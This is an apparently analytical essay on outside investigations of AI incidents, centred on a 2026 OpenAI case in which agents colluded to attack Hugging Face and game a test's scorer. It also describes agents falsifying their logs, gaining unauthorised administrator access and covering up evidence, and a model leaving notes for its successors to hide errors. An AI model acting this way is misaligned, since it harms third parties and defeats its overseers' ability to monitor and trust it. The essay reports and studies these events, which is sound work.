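In July 2026, during a cyber test, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began communicating. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. OpenAI commissioned more than one outside review of the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that advisers including the security company CrowdStrike were checking its understanding of what the models had done in its own network and Hugging Face's, and that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour.

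Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, carried out the METR and Redwood investigation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work at its offices that evening. OpenAI gave them nothing for the work except free use of its models.

The mandate consisted of seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test's design had contributed to their behaviour. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations a day earlier. OpenAI requested the one about the test's design.

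That question was worth asking, because the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. But the answer also puts some of the responsibility on the test, which outsiders designed. None of the seven questions was about why OpenAI kept running the test after its staff noticed suspicious activity.

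OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to the internal system through which the agents later communicated, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. METR could not check the claim about 26 June because doing so was also outside its mandate.

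These dates left out important parts of the incident. Agents had been using unauthorised channels during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. The mandate also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents had attacked anyone else, and how well OpenAI was investigating the incident and planning to prevent another. The investigators could therefore describe the agents' actions in detail but say little about whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped them.

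Within these limits, OpenAI gave the investigators a lot of access. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning, and the investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request more data, which OpenAI provided several times. They could not run the internal model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

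OpenAI kept substantial control over the published report. METR and Redwood had the right to describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, citing its intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. It also stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

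This statement is a useful safeguard because it lets readers know whether the investigators think the company has hidden something significant. It would have been stronger if OpenAI had given up the right to redact anything beyond agreed categories of secrets. As it was, the investigators could report that they disagreed with a redaction but not publish what OpenAI had removed.

OpenAI's comments also led the investigators to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR acknowledges that it was under pressure, since it depends on good relationships with developers and the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders after an accident. METR writes that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", though it stands by its substantive claims.

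Few reviewers admit so clearly that concern about future access affected their work. The admission makes METR more credible, but it also gives readers a reason to trust some parts of the report more than others. Tact could easily have influenced METR's statement that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", though it probably had little effect on the counts of agents and messages. OpenAI granted much more access than it had to, but future investigators should not have to accept the same limits on their questions.

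### How the findings changed with each visit

OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on site. It first gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected and about 150,000 entries from the agents' main message board. When they asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries. The full set arrived late on the last day, so they had almost no time to read it, and they warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

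On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for much broader data, but offered to publish without it if they could explain what was missing. OpenAI chose publication without the data because assembling it would take time. It also invited them back for 5 and 6 August, when they found a way to measure how incomplete their evidence was.

The investigators used the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete. If they were nearly complete, the investigators should have been able to trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. They drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those 15. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the transcripts it had provided covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

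OpenAI invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. This time it had selected the transcripts with a simple search whose rule the investigators knew. They repeated their test and linked 99 of 100 random messages to agents in their records. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they estimated they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

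The last visit changed the findings considerably. The investigators learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which METR estimates affected about 7 per cent of the transcripts. They could now see who had written and read particular messages, which let them work out how the agents' large joint projects had developed. They also discovered that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was an agent's name. According to Platformer, Cotra later described how the investigation had changed her understanding of the attack, which involved more agents than previously known.

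A report based only on the planned two days would have missed most of this. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back and confirming that their evidence was incomplete. But the investigators had no right to return, and if OpenAI had refused, they could only have published a weaker report with a warning.

### AI agents as readers of the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked samples of the results. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often hard to follow, and the investigators had to rely on much of it without checking it.

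The AI reviewers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the explanations of the agents they were studying. In one case an agent used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the AI reviewer did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous".

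GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR did not catch the model lying about the evidence, but was not confident that it would have noticed such lies. A model from another developer might have had different biases, but using one would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor, unless the investigators could run it on OpenAI's computers.

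Any review body would have faced the same volume of text. A panel with several months could have read more of it directly, or given two different models the same transcripts and examined the cases where the models disagreed. A standing body could also have tested its tools on older incidents where it already knew the answer. METR's investigators had to improve their instructions to the agents during the investigation.

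### What the investigation established and what critics wanted

The investigation found that the agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. They knew that the attack was outside their task, but very rarely held back for that reason and did not try to alert a human. These findings broadly support OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to complete the test, but they also show that hundreds of them worked together on something they recognised as forbidden.

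OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew on the outside investigators' findings, but they did not check the report. METR did not see it before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's report covers the full two months of the incident, but in less depth than METR's report covers the attack. Readers therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's account for most of those two months.

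Senator Josh Hawley objected to these limits when he opened an inquiry in September. In a letter to Altman, quoted in Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, he wrote that what was known came from "what limited information you disclosed to and allowed your partner auditors to investigate". He also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Senator Richard Blumenthal sent separate questions, some about the restrictions on the outside investigators, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

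Hawley's complaint about redactions and METR's statement that OpenAI had removed nothing else important could both be correct. METR was judging what mattered to its conclusions about the agents, while Hawley was asking whether OpenAI had been reckless. A detail about what OpenAI's managers knew could matter a great deal to him without affecting METR's conclusions.

Representative Greg Casar criticized more than the terms of the review. He and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the incident when they proposed a pause in advanced AI development, and Casar said the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". A broader mandate for METR would not have satisfied him, because OpenAI could still have refused any investigation.

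The Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs invited Altman to a hearing on 30 September, but he declined to appear, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he said that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems doing.

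*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter also urged companies and the government to publish more about AI capabilities, incidents and how well safeguards work, and cited the Hugging Face attack as a case where more openness would help. Although Painter could tell the senators a lot about the agents, OpenAI had excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from METR's investigation, so he had no independent finding from METR's work on why OpenAI had failed to contain them.

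A lawsuit might produce some of the missing evidence. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, alleging that it had broken the state's computer-access law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the case goes forward, the group could ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal records, including those from the weeks METR could not examine.

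### METR's review of Anthropic's incidents

METR's second investigation of this kind concerns four incidents at Anthropic. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during a cyber test. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

According to CyberScoop, Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, found three of the incidents the next day and disclosed them on 30 July, when it also said it was working with METR on an independent review. It found the fourth in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, in a set that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. An outside review can therefore be useful even before it starts, because the company has to go through its records again to prepare.

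After this discovery, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe as the four. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. But in a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

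The earlier explanation had been more favorable to both the model and the company. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting it without waiting for METR, but outsiders had to rely on it for weeks. METR can now check whether the new explanation is right, including whether Anthropic has underestimated the problem by calling it a more severe form of known faults.

METR has better terms at Anthropic than it had at OpenAI. It can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should help it judge whether the incidents belong to a wider pattern. Employees may share confidential information with its investigators. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but METR would have little recourse if Anthropic changed its mind.

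According to Tom's Guide, METR was still investigating in early October. That month, under a separate arrangement with METR, Anthropic agreed that it could not veto METR's findings on incidents. If the same rule covers this investigation, METR will have considerably more freedom to publish than it had at OpenAI.

METR's close ties to Anthropic's staff make that freedom more important, because readers will want to see the evidence behind a favourable report. METR also tested Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents in March, so if METR now considers whether better monitoring would have caught the incidents, it may have to revisit its earlier advice.

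### Faults of the form and faults of the terms

METR's two investigations help to distinguish the weaknesses of ad hoc review from those of a particular agreement. In both cases the company already knew about the incidents when it invited METR, but Anthropic let METR look beyond the period in which they occurred and OpenAI did not. OpenAI therefore chose the narrow period; a panel formed after the incidents did not require it. Nor did ad hoc review require OpenAI's broad right to redact or its decision to publish only a summary of WilmerHale's findings. Oracle's committee, also formed for a single matter, produced more than a thousand pages that a judge could criticise.

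A late start is harder to fix with better terms, because evidence can change or disappear before investigators arrive. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By 19 July agents had obtained administrator access to the computers that held it, so they could have altered or deleted messages before the copy was made. METR thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, and by the time it reached an agreement with OpenAI, it was too late to make an earlier copy. A body already in place could have asked OpenAI to preserve the records sooner, if OpenAI had told it about the attack.

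Ad hoc investigators also have to learn how a company's systems work during the investigation. METR and Redwood spent part of their six days finding out how OpenAI had assembled the data, which a standing body might already have known. Some of this effort was unavoidable, since OpenAI's own staff were still trying to understand the attack. But the two-day schedule made the problem worse, and OpenAI could have fixed that in the original agreement.

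An ad hoc panel has usually dissolved by the time anyone can check the company's fixes, but the company could agree at the outset to let the panel return six months later, with access to the same systems and the right to publish a second report. METR's mandate did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so the investigators did not test them even on their last visit, a month after the attack.

The ad hoc form also lets the company pick investigators who suit the incident. One remedy would be to have an outside party appoint them. Another would be to borrow the burden of proof from *Zapata* and make the company show, after the report but before anyone relies on it, that the reviewers were independent and the investigation reasonable. Someone would need the power to reject a report that failed this test. A government agency could do so if the company needed its permission to resume testing, as could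 an insurer that refused to pay a claim without an acceptable report.

Even with better terms, the investigators would need the company's agreement to get access. This is one reason Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal investigator with the power to compel documents and testimony.

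## Outside assessors engaged for a fixed term

Outside assessors already embedded at OpenAI could have begun investigating the Hugging Face attack sooner than METR and Redwood Research did. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to bring in such assessors. While their contracts last, they resemble a standing body because they are in place before any incident. Most also resemble an ad hoc body because they have a narrow question to answer and must leave on a set date.

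The heads of both companies had promised something closer to a standing body. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) similarly describes access "comparable to an employee's". It says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them, speak directly to staff, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. An employee's access normally has no fixed end date, and the three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed understood Altman to have promised ongoing access.

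### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI models and ways of evaluating them. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model while it works.

Apollo is to test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developer. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal an attempt. OpenAI has good reason to want these claims tested. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company found its GPT-5.6 Sol model had begun, during training, to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide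 errors and misbehaviour from users.

METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to the blogger thezvi. A separate METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring will go ahead only if the two organisations agree on its scope.

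The table is based on OpenAI's and the assessors' announcements, as thezvi quotes or summarises them. The information on Apollo's access and staff contacts comes from UA.News, and the information on Transluce's staff contacts and Goodfire's access comes from Mother Jones. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | Length | Team | Question | Access | Contact with staff | Publication |
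|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months | Six people | Could models covertly subvert OpenAI's controls, and would OpenAI notice? | Relevant code, training data, training results and checkpoints | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports, from which OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR | Not described | Not described | How did models misbehave in one large training run? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not described | Not described |
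| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not described | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they miss? | Selected models, the tests, their results and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Not described | Interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training, and how can OpenAI fix problems? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Some findings as the work goes on |

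These terms give the assessors much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. In an incident review, those messages could matter more than the model's transcripts because they might show when a manager first heard of a problem and how they responded.

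The four assessments also focus on models and tests. As thezvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a check that Anthropic considers part of an embedded evaluator's job. Transluce's planned return in 2027 would come closest, since OpenAI intends to give it information on how test results influence decisions to release models, but this would require a second agreement.

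In its defence, OpenAI says that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, wrote that assessors would get deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the safety claims under assessment. Narrow questions suit short contracts. Six people can probably test four specific claims in four months, whereas a survey of the whole company might produce only impressions. But OpenAI had to agree to each question, so it could exclude any whose answer it expected to be embarrassing.

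### Whom the working rules protect

An agreed scope protects OpenAI from an open-ended search through its secrets, and the assessor from unfair blame for missing something outside the contract. Apollo's scope covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. Within it, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has promised not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo could find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had kept that promise, since it would have to judge the reason for withholding a document without seeing the document.

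TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo thinks a fully independent assessment requires all the useful data, logs and documents. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Assessors can establish only from the training data whether the developer trained the model to pass that test.

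Secure working conditions mainly protect trade secrets, by reducing the risk that a model's code ends up with a competitor or a hacker. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in which METR and Redwood tried out such conditions. Each organisation sent one researcher, who was escorted on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. These rules may also let the company follow an investigation as it develops, because an escort can see which files the assessors open. A security guard who knew nothing about AI would protect the secrets almost as well as a colleague of the people under review, and would learn much less about the investigation.

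OpenAI also restricts what assessors may publish from conversations. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects OpenAI and readers from careless or wrong remarks. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule works reasonably well for technical facts, which Apollo can often check in the data, but badly for the facts an incident review most needs. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her manager ordered a test to continue after a warning. If the order was spoken, Apollo can't confirm it from logs, so OpenAI would have to vouch for a statement damaging to itself. Asking OpenAI to do so might also identify the engineer. A review could instead publish such a statement as one witness's unconfirmed account, alongside the manager's reply.

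OpenAI said in September that developers and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure protects readers who know how to use it, but the experiment with the jar of coins suggests that it can also make a conflicted adviser less careful. Apollo is a separate organisation, but it has ties to disclose here. It previously worked with OpenAI on research into how models behave when they detect that they are being tested. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, later worked at OpenAI on alignment evaluations and on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. Apollo's four claims cover both subjects, so its team may have to judge work by a former colleague or research that Apollo helped to produce.

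A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move to a company they have assessed, or from one developer to its competitor. Restricting moves to the assessed company protects readers, because the hope of a job there then has less influence on the report. Restricting moves to a competitor protects the developer's secrets. In October, according to Reuters, the companies and evaluators were discussing a milder rule that would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to organisations, METR could not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has agreed to do. If it applied only to individuals, METR could send separate teams, but they would find it harder to compare what they had seen.

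Redaction raises the same problem as withholding information, but after Apollo has seen it. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot object merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer pilot, in which OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood published only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

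Apollo can take some disagreements with OpenAI to the public. It may also explain the terms and limits of its work, which lets readers see how much it could check. But public complaint is a fairly weak remedy, because readers cannot judge a dispute over a passage they have not seen. An arbitrator who had promised secrecy could read the passage and decide whether it contained a real trade secret. That would protect OpenAI's technology without letting OpenAI decide what counted as confidential.

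### The dismissed employees

Assessors also depend on employees' willingness to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the company's reason as "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

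Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their account in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal groups. In it, they say that the company was still writing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says that he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.

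Wang says she had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the company to remove that access, and accidentally opened a sensitive message before it did. By her account, her case had nothing to do with outside reviewers. All three deny leaking information about new model designs to The Information, a technology news site.

OpenAI disputed Balesni's account of fear among his former colleagues and said it remained committed to using outside assessors and working closely with independent safety organisations. Outsiders cannot tell which side is right about the dismissals. The three have an interest in describing their conduct as normal. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its information, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work.

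The effect on the remaining staff depends only partly on who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This account is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but the fear is understandable. Whoever replaces Korbak as METR's contact knows that he lost his job and may not know exactly which of his actions was the reason.

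Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo partly does this. Employees on the approved list know they may talk to Apollo. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but if they ask for a particular engineer, the company learns that the engineer may have something to say.

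This arrangement suits a technical assessment much better than an incident review. If the company knows about the conversation, a researcher who thinks a manager ignored a warning has far more to fear than one who explains how a training run works. An assessor would need permission to hear from any employee in confidence, and the company would have to promise not to punish people for honest answers. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could enforce this promise, since it does not depend on the managers whom employees might accuse.

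All three former employees see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni wrote that in his last week he saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" His objection is fair if Altman's promise was unconditional. But even employee-like access would have needed some contract, so the better criticism is that this one allows so little.

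### Accenture, Goodfire and the open letter

Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, six days after Amodei's pledge. Faculty will test models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is already the customer with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

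On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter says that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. It also says that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business with" the companies. The letter also asks for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Reuters counted more than 200 signatures by October.

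Accenture appears to fail the test on commercial business. Nothing suggests that its fee depends on its findings, but it has money at stake beyond the fee. A report that Claude was unsafe could embarrass Accenture's consultants, who use the product and help other businesses adopt AI. If Anthropic disliked the findings, it could also make the wider partnership more difficult for Accenture without changing the evaluation contract.

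As a big consulting firm, Accenture can hire and train people faster than a small nonprofit, and it can better afford to lose a client. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Accenture would therefore lose future customers if it became known for worthless reports. That pressure only helps if outsiders can tell that a report is worthless, and the developers who might hire Accenture might not mind a lenient one.

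Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that the work is too urgent to wait. Spread evenly over five years, its $1 billion budget is $200 million a year, while under Koivula and Tlaie's proposed common fund each leading company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. This suggests that a shortage of money is not preventing a pool. The industry lacks an organisation that could hold the money and choose the assessors. Anthropic could give itself and other developers a reason to create one by setting a date after which it will no longer pay its evaluator directly.

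METR meets the letter's commercial conditions more easily because it funds its own work at Anthropic. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Excluding every firm with commercial ties might have that result. A developer could use a large firm for routine testing and have an organisation that sells it nothing investigate incidents.

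Goodfire has a different kind of tie to OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. Turning down that much money is some evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent. But OpenAI might make another offer, and Goodfire's owners have reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

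This matters less because Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, not to judge the company. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and on that description Goodfire is hardly a review body. Its work may still make models safer, but OpenAI should not count it as independent scrutiny.

### The dispute over editorial control

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict control on 5 October. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed.

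Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models operated. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

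Neither reply directly contradicts the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI could seek control over many passages without seeking it over a whole text. Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Most of what an embedded assessor learns is confidential, so such a clause can in effect give the company a veto over publication.

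The companies' worry about secrets is reasonable. An account of how an agent avoided its monitors may have to describe the monitors, and a competitor or an attacker could use that description. But readers may need the same details to judge the risk. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence PBC and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

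The agreements that followed were better than the terms the anonymous sources had described. A week after the reported shift, Anthropic exempted METR's embedded team from its veto, and in November OpenAI agreed not to redact Apollo's findings just because they were unfavourable.

Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is harder to defend. If Anthropic treats Faculty as new, the evaluator with the largest commercial tie to the company will also have the least freedom to publish. A new firm may well misunderstand a model, but Anthropic does not need a right of approval to correct its mistakes. It could send comments, which the firm would be free to reject.

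### An incident during the term

An assessor who stays for four months is likely to be there when something goes wrong. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro. No court has tested the allegation yet, and most of these incidents were presumably less serious. Even if there were far fewer, one would still be likely to occur during an assessor's term.

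TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, think outsiders working permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. An outsider could have objected when OpenAI let the cyber evaluation continue despite the warnings. That might have prevented the attack, but only if the outsider had been looking at that evaluation and someone with the power to stop it had been willing to listen.

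The summer pilot is the closest thing to a trial of embedded assessors during an incident. Its two researchers arrived on 21 July, the day after OpenAI copied the agents' message board. They came to examine the monitoring system as it stood on or before that date. METR and Redwood already had people in the building with access to code and staff, but the investigation of the attack started eight days later, under a separate agreement and mandate.

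The November terms would probably lead to the same result in most cases. METR could study the incident if it arose in the training run METR is examining, because METR sets its own priorities within that run. Apollo could cover an agent's attempt to deceive OpenAI if it involved an agreed model during an agreed period. An attack on another company by a newer model would fall outside both scopes. Goodfire monitors training as it happens and might be the first to notice a problem with such a model, but it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Transluce has only six weeks for its whole assessment.

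An assessor whose scope did cover the incident might also have a conflict of interest. If Apollo reported in its first stage that training had not encouraged subversion, and a model then tried to disable its monitors, Apollo would have to ask whether its own report was wrong. OpenAI could avoid this by asking Transluce or METR to investigate instead. Having several assessors is useful as long as at least one has had nothing to do with the system that failed.

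METR's team at Anthropic is in a much better position. With employee-level access, it might learn of an incident without waiting for an announcement, and it could publish its findings without Anthropic being able to veto them. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and it would be most tempted to do so when an investigation was going badly for it. Anthropic could remove that temptation by promising that, once an incident review begins, the team will keep its access until it publishes.

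## Whether a panel can be constituted before the incident

Embedded assessors may already be on site when an incident occurs, but most of them are there to study something else. A developer could instead appoint a panel solely to investigate incidents and leave it idle until one happens. The obvious objection is that nobody can tell which reviewers will be impartial before knowing what they will have to judge. If so, developers can only choose reviewers after an incident, when they already know what the reviewers are likely to find.

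### The case for waiting

The argument against appointing a panel before an incident is that a reviewer's impartiality depends on their ties to the people and systems involved, and nobody knows in advance which those will be. Nobody can therefore check the panel for those conflicts when it is appointed. The developer would also be appointing the panel that later has to judge it.

Many of the ties that bias a reviewer are to the company as a whole. Someone who owns shares in OpenAI, or hopes to work there, is a poor choice to review any incident at OpenAI, whichever engineer or model caused it. A developer can screen for these ties years before an incident, and probably more thoroughly than in the days after one. Ties to particular people also matter, as in the Oracle case, where two professors had to decide whether to accuse a colleague.

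Other ties become conflicts only when the incident happens. A reviewer married to an engineer at Hugging Face would have passed any reasonable check for a panel on OpenAI in June 2026, but would have had a serious conflict a month later. People also change jobs and make investments, so a check that was accurate on the day of appointment may be wrong two years later.

The developer can choose the panel's members before an incident, but somebody has to check them again for conflicts of interest once the facts are known. Judges take office years before they hear a particular case, and they step aside from cases in which they have a stake. Most people would trust a court less if it chose its judges after each arrest.

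The concern about who appoints the panel remains even if the developer waits until after an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to METR only after their incidents, and both still chose their own reviewers. Before an incident, a developer has months to arrange for someone else to choose the panel, such as a trust whose members have no stake in the company. It would struggle to do this in the week after an attack.

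Two parts of the argument are sound, and both are good reasons to keep some seats open. The field is so small that one incident could disqualify nearly everyone in it, for example if most evaluators had helped design the safeguard that failed. A panel chosen early may also lack the right skills. Experts a company picked in 2023 to judge what a chatbot should say might not have known how to reconstruct an attack from 1.2 million messages between agents.

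### The case for appointing early

The opposing argument is that a developer has the most to fear from a review just after an incident, and so has the most reason to choose friendly reviewers and give them a narrow mandate. Delay also favours the developer, because evidence disappears and memories fade while the two sides negotiate.

The risk that a company will select friendly reviewers is greatest when it expects a damaging report. The evidence on whether negotiating after an incident leads to a narrow mandate is mixed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated after the event, but Anthropic gave METR a broader mandate than OpenAI did.

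A panel set up before an incident may get a broad mandate because managers have nothing particular to hide, or a narrow one because lawyers who do not know what is coming try to protect the company from everything. After an incident, public pressure can win investigators better terms than they would have got earlier. Whether that pressure outweighs the company's fear depends on whether it comes from anyone with power over the company.

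The claim about evidence is sound, and AI adds a new reason for it. A 6 October 2026 post in METR's *Updates* warns that AIs have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and argues that developers should protect the tools that record AIs' actions as carefully as any other critical security system. In the Hugging Face attack, agents had the means to alter their own message board before OpenAI copied it.

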